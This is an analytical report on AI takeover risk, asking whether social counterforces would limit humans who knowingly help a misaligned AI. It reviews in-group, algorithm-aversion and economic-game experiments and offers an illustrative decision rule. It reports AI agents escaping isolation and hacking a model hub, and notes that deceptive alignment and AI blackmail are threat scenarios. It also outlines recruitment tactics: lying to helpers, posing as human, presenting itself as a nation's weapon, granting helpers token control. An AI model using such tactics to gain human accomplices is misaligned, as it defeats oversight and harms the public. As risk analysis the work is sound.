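# Species solidarity, stigma and backlash as limits on human collaboration with AI

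## What it would mean to side with an AI, and what might stop people

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and the public did not want and would oppose. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans can no longer remove them. Most writing on the subject is about whether AI systems could bring about a takeover and whether they would try. But an AI that tried would probably find human help useful. Somebody has to sign the lease on a building, or leave a maintenance account open over a weekend, and some people might do these things knowing whom they were helping. It therefore also matters how many people would help, and whether ordinary social pressure would keep that number low enough to be harmless.

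The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, explains why people take the possibility of an AI takeover seriously. Future systems may choose their actions to promote some goal. Money, computing power and political influence help with nearly any goal, so systems with different goals might all seek power, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that those goals include respect for human beings. But Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he calls the case for the most extreme kind of AI power speculative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns against assuming that only a conscious machine could be dangerous. It also quotes Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence. Hadshar thought it hard to be very sure that misaligned AI poses a large existential risk, and equally hard to be sure that it poses none.

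By November 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that AIs able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, but that they also might not. The journalist Jesse Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation in July and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models.

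### Who counts as a defector

A defector is a person who knowingly helps a misaligned AI against other humans. Suppose a woman who runs a small hosting company rents servers to an AI system that has escaped its developers. If the AI has deceived her by posing as a trading firm, she is not a defector. If she works out what the customer is and keeps taking its money, she has defected. If the AI wins and she keeps running the business under the new authorities much as she did under the old ones, she is a complier, a person who obeys whoever is in charge without having chosen that side.

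Compliers need feel no sympathy for their rulers. The Baku Research Institute, in *Rationalist explanations of civil disobedience*, describes people under authoritarian governments who obey without supporting the regime, because they can see that rebelling is not worth the cost. Such people matter mostly after a takeover, when someone has to keep the lights on. Defectors can help to bring the takeover about. (The word "collaborator" might seem the natural one for them, but it fits better the people who helped an occupying enemy power in actual history.)

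To act knowingly, a defector must know that the AI is acting outside human control and that her help works against other people. She need not know its final plans, and she may believe that its rule would be good for everybody. Someone who acts under threat can still be a defector. An official who gives an AI a password because it blackmails him, and who understands what the password is for, is a defector, though a pitiable one. People who suspect something and deliberately avoid asking are harder to classify.

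People whom an AI deceives into helping it may well outnumber those who help knowingly. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a worry that researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a system with long-term goals of its own has an incentive to hide them until humans can no longer interfere. Such an AI gains by lying to its helpers and takes a risk whenever it tells one of them the truth, since a candidate who refuses can go to the police. This limits all the counterforces discussed below, meaning anything social or psychological that lowers the number of defectors, because they only affect people who know they are choosing to side with an AI. Someone who believes they are renting servers to a trading firm, for example, won't feel the shame of treason.

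Some people look like defectors but mostly are not. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contrasts takeover by a misaligned system with a case in which a few humans use a fully aligned AI's obedience to take control of everyone else. Their accomplices betray the public to other humans, which is a much older problem. Other people would openly give power to an AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, written three weeks after she moved to San Francisco, reports that many people there see "handover" as one of the better outcomes, in which humanity survives and a benevolent AI directs its future. She dislikes the idea. Still, it presupposes that people have somehow established the AI's good intentions, so wanting it is quite different from helping a hostile AI.

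Successionists come closer. Sigal Samuel of Vox, quoted in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), defines them as people who believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that we should hand it the world even if we go extinct. Torres finds the label too narrow, because many who reject it still want transformed, posthuman versions of themselves to displace the biological species. Holding either view is not defecting, but a successionist who acted on that belief against other people would be defecting, and would need no payment. Teslo's impression, based on conversations rather than a survey, is that successionism is uncommon and that most people want humanity to survive, and it would be surprising if she were wrong.

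Humans may also lose control to AI without there being a side to join. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes AI replacing human labour and thought step by step in the economy, culture and the state, which weakens the influence people have over those systems through voting and consumer choice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that humans can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. In a world like that, everybody complies and nobody defects, so social defences against treason have no one to stop.

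### The argument in four premises

A hopeful argument about defectors runs like this:

1. Some people would be willing to help a misaligned AI.
2. Counterforces reduce their number.
3. A visible threat strengthens the counterforces.
4. The defectors who remain are too few to matter.

If all of this holds, a misaligned AI would have to win more or less without knowing human help.

This report assumes that some people who understood what an AI was and what it was offering would side with it. That is hard to doubt in a world of eight billion people, where one in a million is eight thousand. If the assumption is false, so much the better, because there would be nobody to hold back. The idea that people might help an AI is not new to governments. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* reports on a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit that imagined terrorists or "AI sympathizers"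 giving a system the goal of self-preservation, which could lead it to break free. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists motives for wanting humanity gone, including vengeance for past genocides, pity for human suffering, and the wish for a "fresh start" in which AI replaces a flawed species. The paper imagines a future in which these motives have become common, so it shows the range of possible reasons but not how many people have them.

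More people could come to side with AI. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that ideologies that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve that pain. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

The claim that counterforces such as species solidarity and stigma limit collaboration with AI is wrong if they don't deter the people inclined to collaborate, or only teach them to keep quiet. It is also wrong if hostility pushes people towards the AI. Someone whose neighbours already despise him for his attachment to a machine has little standing left to lose, and someone who thinks the existing human order is oppressing her may see its anger as a reason to side with the AI. A counterforce that works today could also weaken. For example, people may stop distrusting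 machine judgement after long experience with machines that are usually right.

There is a decent intuitive case that a visible threat would help people resist an AI takeover. Civil wars set groups with competing interests against each other, whereas a takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, so nearly everyone would have a reason to resist. But humanity has a patchy record on problems that threaten it as a whole. A visible threat would not help if fear led people to blame one another, or if seeing a powerful AI convinced undecided people that it would win. The argument would be nearly as weak if a visible threat would help but the AI stayed hidden until resistance was pointless.

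Even if we grant the rest of the argument, its conclusion holds only if the remaining defectors are harmless, which they are not if a handful of them in the right posts can do what the AI cannot do alone.

### A rule for one person's choice

It helps to see what a counterforce would have to change in the mind of a single person. The following rule is this reference's own illustration, with made-up numbers; nobody has fitted it to data. A person defects when

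*pG* + *v* > (1 − *p*)*kF* + *S*

where

- *p* is the chance, as the person perceives it, that the AI wins;
- *G* is the reward for having helped if it does;
- *v* is the value to the person of acting on conviction;
- *k* is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the defector if humans win;
- *F* is the penalty;
- *S* is the stigma the person bears now.

*G* is best read as the gap between how the AI would treat its helpers and how it would treat everyone else, so it covers threats as well as bribes. Bales distinguishes disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation, from incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent daily lives. An AI could disenfranchise the whole species and still keep a few helpers in comfort, so an offer to treat them better need not be absurd. But no court could hold the AI to the bargain afterwards,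 so a sensible person would lower their estimate of *G* to account for the risk that it breaks its promise.

Someone with no convictions either way has *v* = 0. If *G* = 100, *k* = 0.5, *F* = 200 and *S* = 10, the expected gain is 100*p*. The expected punishment is (1 − *p*) × 0.5 × 200, or 100(1 − *p*), and stigma adds 10. The gain equals the combined punishment and stigma when 100*p* = 110 − 100*p*, which gives *p* = 0.55. This person stays loyal at *p* = 0.5, where the gain is 50 and punishment and stigma total 60, but defects at *p* = 0.6, where the gain is 60 and the total is 50. In general, the threshold is (*kF* + *S* − *v*) / (*G* + *kF*).

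Each of the main counterforces acts on different parts of the rule.

| Counterforce | Term | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Species solidarity: readiness to side with humans against non-humans because they are human | *v* | Lowers it, perhaps below zero |
| Algorithm aversion: preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does at least as well | *p*, *G* | Lowers confidence that the AI will win, and trust in its promises |
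| Stigma: loss of standing in the eyes of others, short of any formal penalty | *S* | Raises it |
| Punishment of traitors | *k*, *F* | Raises both, though a heavier penalty deters less the surer a person is of an AI victory |
| Anti-AI backlash: organised or widespread opposition to AI, its builders or its infrastructure | *S*, *k*, *p* | Makes helpers less respectable and easier to catch, and may hold the AI back |

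*p* matters in two ways, because a person who comes to think an AI victory more likely also thinks the reward more likely and the punishment less likely. A visible threat might therefore raise *S*, *k* and *F* and still produce more defectors, if it raised *p* enough. In the Baku Research Institute's formula for protest, the chance of success rises with the share of the population that a person expects to join. *p* could likewise rise with the number of defectors a person expects, which would give them a better reason to defect.

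Polls give only a rough idea of where *p* stands. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered US voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, so many of the 27% may not hold the belief very firmly. A voter who expects the AI to kill everybody also has little to gain from siding with it, so her *p* is high but her *G* is about zero. With the other numbers unchanged, her threshold is 1.1, which no probability can reach.

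The rule leaves out the good or harm a takeover would do to everyone else. In *The paradox of revolution*, the economist Gordon Tullock (1971) analyzed a similar choice, whether to join a revolt. One more rebel hardly changes the result, and a better government also benefits those who stayed at home, so the decision depends on private rewards and punishments. He also allowed for the entertainment value of taking part. This reasoning is weaker for someone who holds a key the AI needs, because her choice changes the AI's odds of success.

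Conviction, *v*, is like Tullock's entertainment value in that a person gets it from the act itself, whoever wins, so it is not multiplied by *p*. It may come from an ideology or from love of a particular AI companion. In the worked case, anyone whose *v* exceeds 110 defects even when the AI has no chance of winning. For most people *v* is presumably negative, because they would experience helping a machine against their own kind as a loss. If *v* were −50, the threshold would rise from 0.55 to 0.8.

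## Favouring humans because they are human

If most people would refuse to help a misaligned AI even for good pay, species solidarity is probably a large part of the reason. Psychologists can't run an experiment on a real takeover, but they have studied in-group favouritism (treating members of one's own group better than outsiders) for more than half a century, and some have included robots in the groups.

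### How little it takes to make a group

In 1971 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and three colleagues published *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, which describes experiments on teenage boys in Bristol. In one, the researchers told each boy that he belonged to a group that preferred the paintings of Klee or to one that preferred Kandinsky, but they had assigned the boys at random. The boys did not know who else was in their group. Each boy then divided points worth small sums of money between two anonymous boys, one from each group, and got nothing himself from the split.

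The options on one choice sheet ranged from 19 points for the boy's own group and 25 for the other group to 7 for his own and 1 for the other. The first split gives both groups more, but the boys tended to move away from it, giving up money for their own group to keep it ahead. Psychologists call groups like these "minimal groups" because they have no history, leaders or quarrel with each other.

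Tajfel and John Turner later explained such results with social identity theory, which holds that people take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to. People therefore look for comparisons that favour their own group, and if there are none they can create one by treating outsiders worse. The bias affects opinions as well as payments. *The black sheep effect* (2019), a paper on robots as teammates, notes that people generally rate members of their own group as more capable, friendly and altruistic than outsiders.

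If a supposed taste for Klee can make people favour their own group, being human should do so easily. But in this theory a group needs another group to compare itself with, and humans have rarely had one. People do compare themselves with animals, but their preference for humans over animals seems to be at least partly learned. In *Becoming speciesist*, Caviola and Wilks (2025) gave children and adults dilemmas that set humans against monkeys, and in both cultures studied the children were less likely than the adults to put humans first. AI could be the missing comparison group, and some experiments suggest that the presence of robots makes differences between humans seem smaller.

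### Robots that pass for human

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, asked people to imagine robots that nobody could tell apart from humans. They were trying to rule out the possibility that people prefer humans only because today's machines are worse at most things. In the first of six experiments, 204 people saw a picture of either a current robot or a human, and the researchers told some of those who saw a human that it was an advanced robot. On a scale from 0 to 10, people's expected comfort averaged 4.30 with the current robots, 5.67 with the humans labelled as robots and 7.01 with the humans labelled as humans. The robot label alone therefore lowered expected comfort by about 1.3 points.

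The next two experiments were designed to find the reason. In the first, 301 people considered shopping at a pharmacy, and their comfort averaged 9.11 with a human employee and 5.35 with a robot that looked identical. Their ratings of how much the employee had consciousness and a soul averaged 8.60 for the human and 1.68 for the robot. In the second, a similar experiment with 201 people and a health shop, those who saw the employee as less of a living organism also thought it had less of an inner life and rated its service lower. This fits the idea that biology is what matters to people, but the researchers collected all these ratings together, so the order of cause and effect is partly an assumption.

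In the fourth experiment, De Freitas and colleagues changed people's beliefs directly. They showed 200 people a video in which a professor argued either that robots could be conscious or that they could not, and asked them to write down why the argument was probably right. People who had heard that robots could be conscious were more comfortable with a robot in a shop (5.11 against 3.88) and more interested in having one as a companion (3.50 against 1.87), even though they felt more strongly that it blurred the line between humans and machines. An AI that could persuade people that it was conscious might remove some of their aversion to it.

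The fifth experiment, with 610 people in the final sample, is the most useful for thinking about defectors because it shows how much people differ. Two days beforehand, the researchers asked participants how strongly they agreed with statements such as the claim that robots will always count for less morally than humans. On average, people again rated the human employee higher than the identical robot, by 6.44 to 5.67, but the difference was significant only among the 65% who scored higher on the earlier questions. A third group first rated the employee as a human and then learned that the employee was a robot. Their second ratings averaged 5.53, no better than those of people who had known from the start, so an AI that wins goodwill by posing as a human may lose it when people find out.

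In the last experiment, 519 people answered questions about robots that would die from radiation while working in mines. People's moral concern for these robots averaged 35 out of 100, compared with 51 for robots described without any such harm and 49 for robots that simply wore out with age. People also thought the mining robots were less able to understand that they were being harmed. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people think less of a robot's mind when they want to use the robot for something unpleasant. That seems right, but people can take this convenient attitude towards a tool without feeling any loyalty to other humans.

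These experiments are decent evidence that people rate robots lower for not being human, but much weaker evidence of species solidarity. Only the last two were preregistered, and nearly all the questions were about comfort, customer service or moral concern for an imaginary robot. Nobody had to choose between a human's interests and a robot's. Some of the results may also reflect many people's sincere belief that no machine can feel anything, however human it looks, rather than favouritism towards humans. That belief could change.

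The share of people who lack the preference altogether, 35%, also matters more than the averages, because a misaligned AI would not need the typical person's help.

### Less kindness, but as much trust

A much larger body of evidence comes from experiments in which people dealt with a partner or imagined doing so. The preprint *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) covers 162 studies that compared a human partner with a chatbot, robot or other artificial agent that did the task equally well. Results from 146 of them could be combined. The preprint reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, measured in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and a negative number here means that people showed less of the measured response towards the artificial partner.

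| What the studies measured | *g* | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | 8 |
| Belief that the partner is responsible for what it does | −0.51 | 12 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | 28 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | 18 |
| Trust reported in questionnaires | −0.11 | 25 |
| Social alignment, such as taking advice or moving in step | 0.00 | 22 |
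| Telling the partner about oneself | 0.03 | 9 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | 13 |

The differences in the first four rows are statistically significant and those in the last five are not. Zhou and colleagues also found no clear difference in how well people performed, how satisfied they were or whether they wanted to deal with the partner again. They conclude that people give artificial agents as much instrumental value as they give humans, but less intrinsic value.

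This gives less reason to hope that species solidarity will keep people from helping an AI. A defector has to rely on the AI's promises and tell it things, but she doesn't have to be kind to it or feel guilty about letting it down. In trust and disclosure, people treated artificial partners about as well as human ones. The finding on trust is firmer for what people did than for what they reported, where a modest difference is still possible. Distrust of machine advice is a separate question, with its own experiments.

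The meta-analysis also gives a reason to be careful with De Freitas and colleagues' results, because imagined encounters seem to exaggerate the gap between human and artificial partners. People who only read about a partner rated artificial ones far lower on qualities such as rapport and empathy (*g* = −0.71), but in live interactions the difference vanished (*g* = 0.08). The gap in liking also vanished when the human and artificial partners looked alike. However, the studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, many of the agents were simple programs or machines secretly operated by people, and each participant dealt with one partner at a time. The studies therefore don't show what people would do if helping the machine meant hurting a person.

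### Cheating a machine that plays fair

Economic games test people's attitudes with some money at stake. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments for *Algorithm exploitation*, using four classic games and one of their own. In the Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. Among American second players whose partner had let them decide, 75% chose 70 points each when the partner was human, but only 34% did when the partner was an AI.

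The second players mostly expected the AI to cooperate (83% had predicted it), and they knew that it had when they made their own choice. They still took advantage of it, and those who did reported almost no guilt (an average of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6). Americans playing first trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a human (78% and 74%), which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding on trust.

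In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. In one, 66% of second players chose the fair split with a human and 56% with an AI, a difference that could easily be chance. In the other, the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players choose at the same time, Japanese players cooperated at almost the same rate with both partners (41% and 42%), while Americans cooperated with a human 49% of the time and with an AI 36%. Japanese players who exploited the AI also felt guiltier about it than Americans did, with average guilt of 2.5. These results suggest that Americans' worse treatment of the AI does not come from a fixed feature of human nature.

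A readiness to cheat machines would cause trouble for an AI looking for accomplices. The woman with the hosting company might take its money, then call the police and feel fine about it. But Karpus and colleagues also found that people cooperated less with an AI only when this served their own interests. The American players who took the 100 points acted out of greed and felt no guilt about exploiting the AI. Such people would be unreliable defenders of humanity if an AI offered them more than other humans did.

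### Robot teammates and human opponents

The best evidence against species solidarity comes from experiments that put loyalty to humans in conflict with loyalty to a team. In *Teammates first* (Fraune, Sabanovic and Smith, 2017) and a series of later studies, people joined mixed teams of humans and robots, competed against other mixed teams, and decided how loud a blast of noise each player would hear. They gave louder blasts to humans on the other team than to robots on their own. They did so even in the early studies, where the robots were less than a foot tall and looked like upside-down cups with eyes.

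In the experiment reported in *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020), 81 students at New Mexico State University came to the laboratory in groups of four. The experimenter randomly split each group into two teams, each with two humans and two robots, and gave every human and robot a coloured armband. The students met their robot teammates and then went to separate rooms to guess the prices of items such as couches and watches. After each round, one member of the winning team assigned a noise level to each of the eight players, including themselves. The levels ran from 80 to 135 decibels in steps of five, and a player could use each level only once, so they could not treat everyone alike. A chart marked 120 decibels as the threshold of pain.

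Much of this was staged. Each student played alone against simulated partners, the computer let each team win half the time, and nobody heard anything above 100 decibels. The experimenter also told the students that the robots heard much as humans do and found the noise just as unpleasant.

The students gave the softest noise to humans on their own team, followed by robots on their own team and then humans on the opposing team, and the loudest to robots on the opposing team. They favoured humans over robots by about the same margin on both teams, whereas people in the earlier studies had treated opposing humans and opposing robots much alike. Team membership still had a larger effect than being human. Its partial eta squared was 0.59, which means that it accounted for 59% of the variation in noise levels once the other effects are set aside, compared with 0.18 for being human.

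Fraune mainly wanted to find out whether the robots' appearance mattered. Social identity theory suggests it might, because typical members of a group tend to get more of the benefits of belonging to it, and a robot that looks human is a more typical member of a mostly human world. Forty-five students worked with Nao robots, which have heads, arms and legs and greeted them in English. The other 36 worked with iRobot Creates, which have the same body as a Roomba vacuum cleaner and only beeped. The students treated the humanlike robots more as they treated humans. But in both conditions they spared the robots wearing their own team's armband at the expense of the opposing humans, and the difference between the conditions was not significant.

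The questionnaire results were less dramatic. Students liked their robot teammates and their human opponents about equally (5.64 and 5.57 out of 7), although they felt more like part of a group with the robots (4.49 against 3.73). They felt less positive emotion towards the vacuum-cleaner robots than towards the opposing humans. Fraune also writes that students rated their own robots as more able to feel and act than the opposing humans, but the averages she reports show the opposite. The robots' capacity to feel averaged 3.67 and the humans' 5.46, so the students still seem to have distinguished people from robots.

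The result has held up in other settings. Fraune reports a follow-up with 102 participants in which the teams of four contained one, two or three robots, and the number of robots made no difference. Collins, Fraune and colleagues ran the game with Japanese students in *Ties That Bind* (2024), and these students also favoured the humans and robots on their own team over those on the other. The Japanese students treated robots better than Americans did.

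### Does the team outrank the species?

People sometimes choose a machine over a human when the machine is on their side, though they may not always do so. Retaliation alone does not explain this preference. The computer made the simulated opponents send the students louder noise than their teammates did, but in an earlier study people favoured their team before they had heard any noise from anyone else. Loyalty to a human teammate does not fully explain it either, because in the teams with three robots the participant was the only human.

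A stronger objection concerns the noise levels. Students had to give each player a different level, so a slight preference would produce the same ranking as a strong one. They could also have kept all eight players between 80 and 115 decibels, below the stated threshold of pain. The experiment therefore shows whom people put first, but not how much harm they would do to a stranger for a robot's sake. The experimenter had also told the students that the robots suffered as much as humans, so sparing a robot looked like a kindness. People who believed that robots feel nothing might have behaved differently.

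The low stakes are another fair objection to Fraune's results. The participants were students playing a guessing game for course credit, and the experimenter had described the noise as just another part of the game. Someone who subjects a rival to a loud noise in a laboratory may still be horrified at the thought of helping a machine to hurt that rival. But the same objection applies to nearly all the evidence in this section. The American players who cheated the AI were playing for a bonus of at most two dollars, and De Freitas and colleagues' participants were rating imaginary shop assistants. Dismissing Fraune's results as trivial would mean dismissing those too, which would leave very little experimental evidence that species solidarity exists.

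Low stakes could also have made the loyalty weaker than it would be in real life. The students had known their robots for only a few minutes, while soldiers work with bomb-disposal robots for much longer. Fraune cites research in which squads that had bonded with such a robot hesitated to send it into the danger it was built for.

The students in Fraune's experiments were competing against another team rather than against machines as a group, and species was a secondary fact about the players. In an open war between all humans and an AI, team and species would coincide, so both loyalties would favour the same side. Fraune's results give no reason to doubt that most people would then side with the humans, but they suggest that species solidarity depends on people seeing the conflict as one between humans and machines.

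### An AI that belongs to somebody

They may well not see it that way, because AI systems have owners. A company's staff build a model and spend their working days with it, and a government may come to treat its country's best models as national assets. Employers also have reasons to encourage attachment to AI systems. *Work with a robot to create a stronger team, a study says* (2019), a World Economic Forum article, describes an experiment in which 114 people, in teams of two humans and two robots, moved water bottles from one place to another. When the researchers encouraged people to identify with both the robots and the team, those people grew attached to the robots and their teams worked better. The article advises firms like Amazon to invest in such attachments.

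Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers that its model has escaped the company's control and is copying itself to outside servers. The people trying to shut it down work for a competitor, or for a foreign government she regards as an enemy. If she knowingly covers for the model, she is a defector, but she may not feel like one, because she thinks of the model as "ours" and the people she is working against were already her opponents.

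In the rule for one person's choice, loyalty to her side in a human conflict raises *v*. If helping the model feels like patriotism, and *v* is +50 instead of the earlier −50, she defects once the AI's chance of victory reaches 30% rather than 80%. A misaligned AI would therefore benefit from presenting itself as one side's weapon in such a conflict, and there are many.

However, the robots in these experiments never turned on their teammates. A misaligned AI would eventually have to act against the people who saw it as a teammate, and groups often judge a disloyal member more harshly than an outsider. The engineer would probably stop being loyal to the model once she discovered it was also working against her company, but by then she might already have given it the time it needed.

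## Whether distrust of algorithms lasts as AI improves

An AI looking for accomplices would have to convince them that its plan will work. Someone who thinks that machines have poor judgement will put *p*, the AI's chance of winning, too low to justify the risk of helping. Psychologists call this attitude algorithm aversion, and they call the reverse, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a human's, algorithm appreciation. "Algorithm" here covers anything from a simple formula to a chatbot. Researchers have found both preferences, but the aversion looks weaker in experiments from 2020 onwards than in earlier ones, so it may not discourage people from helping an AI for long.

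### Betting on a forecast

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well past applicants had done at the school. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some people first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how they had done, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants.

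The model was the better bet in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about business students, and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, and in most of the studies this included those who had seen it beat the human. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Those who had seen only their own forecasts were not significantly less confident in themselves, although their errors were larger than the model's.

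Later writers often cited this as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, object that the control groups in those studies, who had seen neither the model nor the human make a mistake, chose the model more often. In their experiments, they gave everybody identical advice and varied only the label. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, heard an estimate of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. Some were told the estimate came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. Both were true, because the algorithm had averaged the guesses of 415 people in an earlier experiment.

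Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first guess towards the advice they received. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, which gives the advice a weight of 0.45. That was the average weight when the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 when it came from people. People also preferred the algorithm's advice when they predicted how songs would rank in the charts and how attractive one stranger would find another. Researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the attractiveness result expected people to prefer human advice.

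The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues had also noticed that people seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which hurt their accuracy. This is mildly good news, because experts' help would be especially useful to a misaligned AI, and they may be slower to defer to it. But their reluctance seems to come from confidence in themselves, and it could disappear once an AI had clearly outperformed them for years.

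### Why people turn away from machines

One explanation is that people forgive human mistakes more readily than mechanical ones. Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who takes a detour on a hunch, arrives late and shrugs it off, but who would lose faith in a satnav that made the same error. If this carries over to conspiracies, an AI could lose a helper's confidence through one visible mistake, such as a wrong prediction about what the police will do. The same reaction could also hurt the defenders, who will probably rely on software to spot AI systems that are out of control. People may stop listening to that software after a few false alarms.

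Another explanation is loss of control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey again let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, but allowed some of them to adjust the algorithm's numbers. People were willing to use the algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly. If a little control is enough, an AI could let a human helper decide minor details while giving up almost nothing itself, and she might feel in charge of the arrangement.

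People may also fear that a machine will overlook what is unique about them. In 2019 Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge reported ten experiments in which people preferred medical care from a human to care from an equally competent AI. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer, where patients often want a human doctor even when an AI reads the images more accurately, because they feel the decision requires someone to understand their particular circumstances.

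However, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in a reply to the ten experiments, argue that people preferred humans only when the human and the AI had equally good records. In the same data, people clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record. If they are right, then at least in medicine, the fear of being treated as a number tends to sway people when the records are equal, but not to stop them from choosing an AI with a better one.

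### Ability is not always enough

The largest attempt to reconcile these findings, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Qin and colleagues argue that people prefer an AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and also see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer the human.

Qin and colleagues report these preferences as Cohen's *d*, which is measured in standard deviations, like Hedges' *g*. A positive *d* means that people favoured the AI. *d* was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 61% of the ratings of the AI are above the average rating of the human when *d* is 0.27, and about 31% are when it is −0.50.

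The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives a separate figure for each combination of the two conditions, with eight extreme results excluded.

| | Personal treatment seen as unnecessary | Personal treatment seen as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

For tasks where nobody needs personal treatment, people are clearly averse to less capable AI but mildly appreciative of more capable AI. Greater ability makes no visible difference when people want personal treatment, which is hard to reconcile with Pezzo and Beckstead's reading of the medical experiments. However, the table compares different tasks rather than tracking attitudes to a single task as AI gets better at it.

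Helping an AI to take power has no obvious place in this table. A person who only wants to know which side will win needs a good forecast, and the AI's ability would count in its favour. A person who wants to know how the AI would treat her afterwards is asking about her own case, and in the studies behind the table, the machine often gave everybody the same treatment. But Qin and colleagues included no articles published after 2022, and a chatbot that remembers months of someone's conversations may no longer seem to overlook what is individual about that person.

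### Aversion has been shrinking

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, looked at how people's responses to AI changed over time. They combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people. Most of these results compared an AI with a human expert. On average, people showed a small aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21), but the results varied enormously between studies.

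| Responses to AI compared with a human | *d* |
|---|---|
| All results | −0.21 |
| Studies from 2015–2019 | −0.42 |
| Studies from 2020 onwards | −0.12 |
| Judgements of competence and the like, from 2020 onwards | 0.02 |
| Feelings, from 2020 onwards | −0.17 |
| Behaviour, from 2020 onwards | −0.19 |
| AI with limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| AI with extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| Robots | −0.83 |

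By the 2020s, people in these experiments rated AI about as competent as humans, but they still felt somewhat worse about it and were less inclined to use it. The aversion also depended on the AI's autonomy, and was too small to distinguish from zero when the AI had little.

The figure for robots is less reliable than it looks. It rests on only 13 of the 440 results, and Qin and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. The findings may differ because the studies used different robots, since a robot waiter is less alarming than a driverless bus.

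The decline over time also comes from comparing different experiments, so researchers in 2022 may simply have asked about more appealing uses of AI than researchers did in 2016. But a third team, Li, Lai and Wang (2025), also found a decline. In *From Tools to Agents*, they analysed 287 results, many of them probably from the same experiments, and found an average *d* of −0.15. After they adjusted for differences between the studies, acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year. At that rate the remaining aversion would take several years to disappear, whereas Zehnle and colleagues' figures suggest that it had nearly gone.

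Li and colleagues found that people accepted AI less when it carried out decisions than when it only gave advice, by 0.34 standard deviations. People also accepted it less for moral decisions. Acceptance was 0.48 standard deviations higher when people saw the AI as more capable than a human, but they saw it that way in only 21 of the 287 results. That share would presumably be much larger in experiments with today's systems.

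Zehnle and colleagues' experiments end in 2023, so participants were judging systems far weaker than the models of 2025 and 2026, and often only a written description of a system. If people respect AI more as it becomes more capable, the average may since have moved past zero, but news of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers may have moved it back. These experiments can't show which has happened.

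### Aversion gives way to small changes

Companies that sell AI want customers to trust it, so researchers have put a lot of work into reducing aversion to algorithms. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on how to reduce it. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The paper singles out two methods for further research, which are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

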